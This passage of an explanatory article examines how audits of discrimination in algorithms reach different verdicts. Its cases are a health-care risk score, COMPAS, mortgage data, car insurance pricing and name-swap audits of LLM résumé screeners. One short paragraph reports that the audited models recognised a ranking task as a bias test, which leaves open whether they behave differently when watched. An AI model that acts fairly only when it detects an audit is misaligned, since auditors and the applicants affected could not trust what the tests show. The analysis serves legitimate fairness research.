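The software predicted the cost of care about as accurately for Black patients as for white patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

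Like Becker's test, this comparison holds the output fixed and looks for a difference in the outcome, so it can mislead in a similar way. Black patients in the hospital's data were sicker on average (1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2), so some difference at the same score could arise even if the score did not depend on race among equally ill patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues also had evidence that avoids this problem. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients' care. Holding the specific illnesses fixed reduced the difference to $1,144. An accurate prediction of cost will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white one. The researchers suggest that Black patients get less care because of practical obstacles, such as transport and work, and because of how doctors treat them and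 how much they trust doctors.

The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group depended on which outcome the model predicted. Among new models trained on the same kind of data, that share was 14.1% for the model predicting total cost, 21.0% for the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for chronic conditions.

The manufacturer confirmed the finding by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758. The results from 2013 to 2015 describe the original score.

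There was some reason to predict cost, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But they save money mainly by preventing medical crises, so illness is the better measure of who needs them. Someone had to make that judgement before data on illness could reveal the disparity.

### COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) matched scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later criminal records. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as medium or high risk, so the odds of such a rating were about 2.7 times as high for Black defendants.

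ProPublica then fitted a regression to 6,172 defendants. It conditioned on age in three bands, sex, number of earlier offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The odds ratio fell to 1.6. From this, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, but that figure holds only for the regression's baseline defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend. His chance of a higher score was 18% if he was white and 26% if he was Black.

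The regression's covariates include a defendant's age and record, which a court can see, and reoffending, the true outcome Y, which nobody knows when COMPAS produces the score. ProPublica also conditioned on Y alone. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher score.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, conditioned on the score instead. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants with higher scores. COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides, because 51% of all the Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones. If it had made each kind of error equally often in both groups, at its overall rates, 67% of the higher-scoring Black defendants and 56% of the higher-scoring white defendants would have reoffended. This would have widened the gap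 in Northpointe's comparison.

The later dispute was about age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct COMPAS's secret formula. They estimated what age alone contributes from the lowest scores in the data at each age. By this estimate, a 25-year-old gets about 0.87 points more on the raw scale than a 45-year-old, yet ProPublica's regression put both in the same age band. If Black defendants within a band were younger, the regression would have attributed part of the effect of age to race.

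Rudin and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of age from COMPAS scores, then used criminal history to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly, so they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because a real disparity may improve predictions very little. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error of their best model from 0.521 to 0.506. If race divided people into two equal groups with a constant gap between them, the gap would be

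√[(0.521² − 0.506²) / 0.25] ≈ 0.25 points.

By their own estimate, a defendant in his twenties would have to be more than four years younger to get a similar increase. This calculation is rough, and their other models imply somewhat smaller gaps, but it shows that "weak" is a judgement about how large a gap matters.

Their reconstruction also left much of the score unexplained. COMPAS draws on up to 137 questionnaire items, including one about how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. The researchers did not have the answers to many of these items, and any of the missing answers could be a proxy for race.

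Even with a correct model of age, people could still disagree about whether age should excuse a disparity. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violent crime to age. Young people do reoffend more often, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency.

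The data on reoffending do not resolve the dispute either, because they record new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. Researchers still use the Broward County records to try out new methods, as Ferrara and colleagues did with Condor, but a better test cannot recover the missing questionnaire answers or unrecorded crimes.

### Mortgage approvals

The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021) describes a news organisation's audit of American home loans. The data recorded lenders' decisions, which combine underwriting software's recommendations with staff judgement. Martinez and Kirchner report the main results in *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms*, based on more than 2 million applications for conventional mortgages in 2019. With 17 factors held fixed, lenders were more likely to reject applicants of colour than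 white applicants, by 80% for Black applicants, 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants.

The 17 factors included income and neighbourhood. *How mortgage algorithms perpetuate racial disparity in home lending* (Brancaccio and Conlon, 2021) reports that they also included two that lenders had said would explain the disparities: the applicant's debts relative to income, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. But the public data lacked credit scores, which lenders rely on heavily and which differ between racial groups. The Markup named the seven lenders with the widest disparities. Inman's *Deep dive into mortgage data claims glaring racial disparities* (2021) reports that all seven said they complied with fair lending law, and that several disputed the analysis.

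In 2022 the Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo published an analysis of confidential mortgage records that included credit scores. They found that recorded risk factors explained most of the difference in rejections, leaving gaps of one to two percentage points. Factors missing from the records explained some of those remaining gaps.

The two results are on different scales, which makes the contrast look greater than it is. If a lender rejects 5% of white applicants and is 80% more likely to reject similar Black applicants, it rejects 9% of those Black applicants, a gap of 4 percentage points. At the same lender, a gap of 1.5 points would mean that Black applicants were 30% more likely to be rejected. The disparity in the fuller data therefore appears much smaller than the one The Markup found, but not necessarily trivial.

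Omitting credit scores probably caused omitted-variable bias, since a lender has good reason to care whether an applicant has repaid earlier debts. But including them could introduce included-variable bias. Many credit scores count mortgage payments but not rent, for example, which disadvantages people from families that have never owned a home. An auditor could check whether Black and white borrowers with the same score default equally often, but the application records don't show repayment, and rejected applicants have no loan to repay.

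The economists also had the underwriting software's recommendations, which reflect details of an application that the other records omit. An analysis that conditions on these recommendations can detect lenders who depart from them unequally across groups, but it will not count any disparity that the software produces.

### Car insurance in England and Wales

In 2024 the consumer group Citizens Advice estimated that people from ethnic minorities paid £307 a year more for car insurance, although British insurers say they do not collect data on ethnicity or use it to set prices. The sample was 20,495 people who had sought debt advice. The estimate controlled for sex, age, income and disability, but not for location or claims.

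The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, answered with a much larger study in 2025, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies from between 2019 and early 2024. They had no record of customers' ethnicity, so they used the share of residents from ethnic minorities in each customer's neighbourhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They conditioned on variables including the customer's age group, whether the area was urban or rural, details of the policy and, most importantly, the insurer's own estimate of claim costs.

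In Luton, where 43% of people are from ethnic minorities, the average premium was £627. Conditioning on these factors reduced the gap there from almost £300 to £28. The remaining gap was £24 in West London, £13 in Bradford and £4 in Ipswich, where 6% of people are from ethnic minorities. In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds, an FCA director, presents the study as a response to Citizens Advice's concerns.

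The £28 is the difference between Luton's premiums and those the model predicts for similar customers in an area where everyone is white. It is not a comparison between ethnic groups, so it cannot directly replace the £307. If only Luton's ethnic minority residents paid the difference, it would come to about £65 each. More likely, everyone there pays it, because insurers set prices by area.

A more serious limitation is that the most important covariate, expected cost, comes from the companies under audit. If an insurer's model overestimates claims in areas with many ethnic minority residents, the premium and the expected cost are both too high, and conditioning on expected cost hides the overcharge. The study therefore tests whether insurers add a larger margin in these areas, not whether their risk estimates are fair.

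Barakov and colleagues tried to test the estimates against data on actual claims. On average, expected costs exceeded actual costs by a similar amount in most areas, whatever their ethnic make-up, which is some evidence that the estimates are fair. The difference was slightly larger in the tenth of areas with the most ethnic minority residents. But when the researchers left out policies with a recorded claims cost of zero, the pattern reversed, and actual costs rose faster than expected costs as the ethnic minority share increased.

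The researchers could not decide between the two results because 53% of the claims figures were missing or zero. Many zeros must be genuine, since most drivers make no claim in a given year, and insurance models routinely allow for this. But some zeros stood for late or unreported claims, and they couldn't tell which.

They suggest that operating costs, or risks that the estimates leave out, might explain the remaining gap. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* describes a less conclusive comparison of quotes for the same 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta. Quotes averaged £1,975 in one part of Sandwell, near Birmingham, and £2,796 in a nearby area with a larger ethnic minority population, although the two areas had similar official scores for crime and road accidents. The comparison covers only one pair of areas, and insurers may have had claims data that distinguished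 them.

### What decided each verdict

In every case, the verdict depended heavily on one covariate or on the choice of outcome.

| System | Deciding choice | One result | The other result | Data on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring games | Whether to condition on position | Black applicants' rate is 90% of the highest | 82 of 772 positions fail for Black applicants | None |
| Health-care score | Cost or illness as the outcome | Nearly equal costs at the same score | Black patients 26% sicker at the same score | Detailed, for all patients |
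| COMPAS | Age in three bands or in years | Odds of a higher score 1.6 times as high for Black defendants | "At most weak" dependence on race | New arrests only |
| Mortgages | Whether to include credit scores | Black applicants 80% more likely to be rejected | Gaps of one to two points | None for rejected applicants |
| Car insurance | Whether to include expected claims costs | Almost £300 in Luton | £28 in Luton | Incomplete |

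Sampling error contributed little to these disagreements. The smallest audit covered more than 6,000 people, and ten times as many records of the same kind would not have settled any of the disputes.

Outcome data came closest to settling the dispute in the case of the health-care score, where the researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and medical records for everyone it scored, including patients who never entered the programme. The FCA could also repeat its analysis with actual claims if insurers supplied complete records.

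Credit scores and expected claims costs are also predictions, which companies make from much the same information as the decisions under audit. Conditioning on these predictions removed most of the gap in both cases, so the next step is to audit them against actual defaults and claims.

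## Can querying the classifier replace conditioning?

The audits of real systems worked mainly from records of past decisions. An auditor who can also submit inputs to the classifier can test whether changing one attribute of a person would change the decision. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, two queries are enough to determine this for that person, with no sampling error. The auditor also no longer needs the groups to overlap in the records. If nobody in group b earns over $200,000, the auditor can invent an applicant who does.

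### Changing the group and nothing else

If a classifier receives the protected attribute, the auditor can submit every applicant twice, once as a member of each group. Any difference in output shows that the classifier uses group membership directly.

Swapping the protected attribute doesn't reveal the disparity at the lender that approves only applicants in postcode P, home to 70% of group a and 30% of group b. The lender's classifier doesn't receive the protected attribute, so the swap changes no decisions, even though the groups' approval rates differ by 40 points. Holding every other input fixed amounts to conditioning on all of them, so the classifier again passes trivially. The auditor could change the postcode along with the group, but deciding which inputs to change means choosing a conditioning set.

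When an application has no field for race, an auditor can change a signal of race, such as the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 large language models. Each model screened 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and decided whether to offer a phone interview. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The table shows five of the models.

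| Model | Yes to the white name only | Yes to the Black name only | Gap in favour of white names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | −1.60 points |

Only pairs with different answers carry information about the gap. If b and c are the numbers of pairs that differ in each direction, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), apart from a small correction. This is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic with each pair as its own stratum. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

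Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four had no significant gap. Seven of the nine results remained significant after correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation contains only GPT-3.5-turbo.

A model can also be very sensitive to names and still have a small average gap. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), yet its gap was only 0.16 points. It may have favoured white names for some jobs and Black names for others, or reacted to individual names in ways unrelated to race. Pairs with two white names would help distinguish these explanations, but the study had none.

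Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40,726 requests to test five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. To check that their rankings could reveal disparities, they planted artificial ones in the triage data and reliably recovered the larger ones, but not those as small as the effects in dispute. The result therefore rules out large disparities in these tasks more firmly than small ones.

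The way an auditor asks the question can affect the result as much as the candidates' names. When models ranked four candidates, the first on the list gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any Vohra and Ravikiran found for race. When Chen and Xiao (2026) made models choose between résumés in *Beyond the Name*, one comparison of selection rates between groups gave a ratio of 0.39, far below four-fifths, but the disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

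Models may also recognise the audit. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models ranked near-identical applications and were asked in a separate session what the ranking had been for. They described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked the applications equal whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. But equal rankings in such an obvious test are only weak evidence that the models treat applicants equally in use.

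### Proxies that a name swap leaves in place

A résumé can reveal someone's background without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 variants with different languages, activities and hobbies. The models they tested could infer ethnicity and sex from these details, and favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Swapping the name on such a résumé would leave these details unchanged.

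Chen and Xiao held the stated language fixed and varied only a passage about community activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time, but any common effect on minority candidates' suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. In Tschantz's terms, the passage had the capacity to reveal ethnicity, but the results showed little sign of proxy use. The evidence on shortlisting is weaker because most models shortlisted everyone.

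A variable that predicts the protected attribute and is used by the model is not necessarily an objectionable proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a test for the sickle-cell gene variant, which is more common in some racial groups. A model that uses the result to predict sickle-cell anaemia uses a variable associated with race, but for an obvious medical reason. Some definitions therefore also require that using the variable causes the disparity, or that the model uses the variable because it predicts the protected attribute.

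### Searching inside the model

With access to the model's code, an auditor can look for proxies among its intermediate calculations as well as its inputs. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, split a program into an intermediate result, u, and the rest of the program, which uses u. They then measure two things. One is how closely u and the protected attribute predict each other:

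association = 1 − [H(u | A) + H(A | u)] / H(u, A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Association is 0 if u and A are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The other measure is influence, the probability that a person's output changes when u takes the value it has for someone else chosen at random. The method reports any u that exceeds a threshold on both.

It can find a proxy that leaves no overall disparity, as in this variation on one of their examples. A lender has 100 applicants from each group. Everyone in group a lives in postcode P and everyone in group b lives elsewhere. Half of each group say they are keen to borrow. The lender approves applicants in P who are keen and applicants elsewhere who are not, so each group gets 50 loans and demographic parity holds. But the check "lives in P?" has an association of 1 with group and an influence of 0.5, because replacing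 its answer at random changes the decision half the time. A conditional audit would also find the disparity among equally keen applicants if L included keenness, but not if L were an income variable unrelated to keenness.

Thresholds are hard to choose. For the earlier lender, with 70% of group a and 30% of group b in postcode P, the same check has an influence of 0.5 but an association of only 0.06. A proxy responsible for a 40-point gap would therefore look minor if judged by its association, which is measured from 0 to 1.

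Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes a measure of capacity that is easier to interpret in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma looks for any range of an input's values that is much more common in one group than in the other. The measure is a density ratio, which for postcode P is 70/30, or 2.3. A ratio threshold sets the same standard for groups of different sizes. A rule that instead flagged values at which 95% of people belonged to the group would require a ratio of 19 for a group that made up half the population, but about 614 for one that made up 3%. Sharma's test doesn't examine the model, so it cannot show whether the model uses the input.

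Datta and colleagues applied their method to a decision tree trained on the Adult census data without a column for sex. The tree first split on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Relationship status was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the output.

Two programs can give the same output for every input while only one of them computes a proxy along the way. Datta and colleagues accept this because they proved that no definition based only on the function a model computes can meet four reasonable requirements. A firm could therefore hide a proxy by rewriting its program. Their software also can't handle deep neural networks, and it may miss weak proxies that matter only in combination.

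### Comparing explanations

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) presents the Equal Treatment Inspector, which compares the reasons for a classifier's outputs across groups. The method first computes Shapley values, which divide the difference between a person's score and the average score into a contribution from each input. It then trains a second classifier, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these contributions.

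Suppose a lender gives ten points for long employment and ten for owning a home. Everyone in group a has long employment and rents, while everyone in group b has short employment and owns a home. All applicants score ten, so demographic parity holds. If the groups are equally large, employment contributes +5 and housing −5 relative to the average for everyone in group a, and the reverse for group b. The inspector can therefore identify every applicant's group from these contributions.

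The AUC measures the inspector's success as the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, counting ties as half. Mougan and colleagues prove that if the explanations are independent of group, the AUC is 0.5 for any inspector. A valid test of whether the AUC is 0.5 therefore limits false rejections, provided that the Shapley values are exact, though software often approximates them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular inspector will find a real difference, so an AUC of 0.5 does not prove equal treatment.

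Independent explanations also guarantee demographic parity, because a person's score is the average score plus the sum of the contributions in their explanation. The standard is therefore stricter than demographic parity, and it doesn't allow for legitimate covariates. If the hypothetical lender's score depended on income alone, it would satisfy conditional independence given income. But 60% of group a and 30% of group b are high earners, so an inspector could reach an AUC of 0.65 and the lender would fail.

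Ferrara, a co-author, writes that an inspector that does better than chance proves that the model treats groups differently. In this example, though, the lender applies the same rule to everyone, and the groups differ only in income. When Mougan and colleagues used the method on American income data, education stood out as a source of unequal treatment between racial groups. From this result, an auditor learns which input to investigate but not whether using it is wrong.

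An auditor could instead test whether the explanations are independent of group given L. The income-only lender would pass, but the lender that rewards employment and home ownership would still fail unless L included one of those inputs.

### Querying until the evidence is strong enough

Queries can be expensive or limited, so an auditor may want to stop as soon as the evidence allows. Sequential tests allow this for recorded decisions, and the one Pitsiorlas and colleagues propose can also use richer outputs from the classifier. It reports a violation when a gap above the tolerance fits the data at least 16 times as well as a gap within it, and compliance when a gap within the tolerance fits at least 4.75 times as well as one above it.

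For example, suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the classifier has approved 40 of 100 people from group a and 20 of 100 from group b. A gap above the tolerance fits these results about 15 times as well as one within it, so the auditor continues.

The table shows the average number of queries for one model on each dataset, with a limit of 4,000. A logit is the model's score before conversion to a probability.

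| Data and criterion | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey, demographic parity | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, demographic parity | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| American Community Survey, equal opportunity | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, often inconclusive |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 2,751, often inconclusive | 2,757, often inconclusive | 2,512, often inconclusive |

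Using logits reduced the number of queries by more than half for demographic parity but didn't help with equal opportunity. The results are not fully comparable, because the audits with scores and logits test for a gap in averages, with a separate tolerance.

None of these audits tests parity given L or equalised odds. An auditor could run a separate demographic parity audit in each of 20 income bands. Even if every band were as easy to judge as the Adult data, this would take about 3,800 queries before correcting for multiple tests.

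Pitsiorlas and colleagues' method determines when to stop querying but not whom to ask about. Choosing those people well can save more queries. Suppose the answers so far fit two rules, one that approves every high earner and one that approves only high earners in postcode P. A query about a high earner outside P eliminates one rule, but a query about one inside P eliminates neither because both rules approve that person.

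In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. They train two stand-in models that match the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest, and query the cases on which the two disagree most. The method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02 for a toxic-comment detector with a planted disparity, compared with 5,956 for stratified random sampling. For a commercial model that inferred occupations from biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. The method estimates a difference in ranking accuracy between groups, not parity given L, and it requires a large pool of cases with known groups and true outcomes.

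### What queries cannot supply

The gap at each value of L depends on how the classifier f treats the remaining inputs W and on how W differs between the groups. Queries reveal only the first of these. Two queries, one inside postcode P and one outside, may be enough to reveal the lender's rule. But under that rule, the gap is 40 points in favour of group a if 70% of group a and 30% of group b live in P, zero if half of each group live there, and 40 points in favour of group b if the shares are reversed.

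An auditor who invents equal numbers of applicants from each group in each postcode would find no gap, whatever the real population looks like. Outside auditors often have to invent their queries because, as *P2NIA* (2025) points out, they are unlikely to know the distribution of the training data.

An auditor who has a representative sample of people with group, L and W on record can submit all of them to the classifier and then run an ordinary conditional independence test on the outputs. The sample can include people who never applied, or whom a recruiter rejected before they reached the classifier. Queries can fill in these missing outputs, but the auditor still has to condition on L.

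Queries also do not reveal the true outcome. They can show that a lender relies on postcode, but not whether people in P are more likely to repay. Datta and colleagues found that a model trained on Japanese credit records that excluded sex relied heavily on whether applicants were jobless, which was associated with sex. They note that a lender might justify this reliance as a business necessity. Their method leaves that decision to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person.
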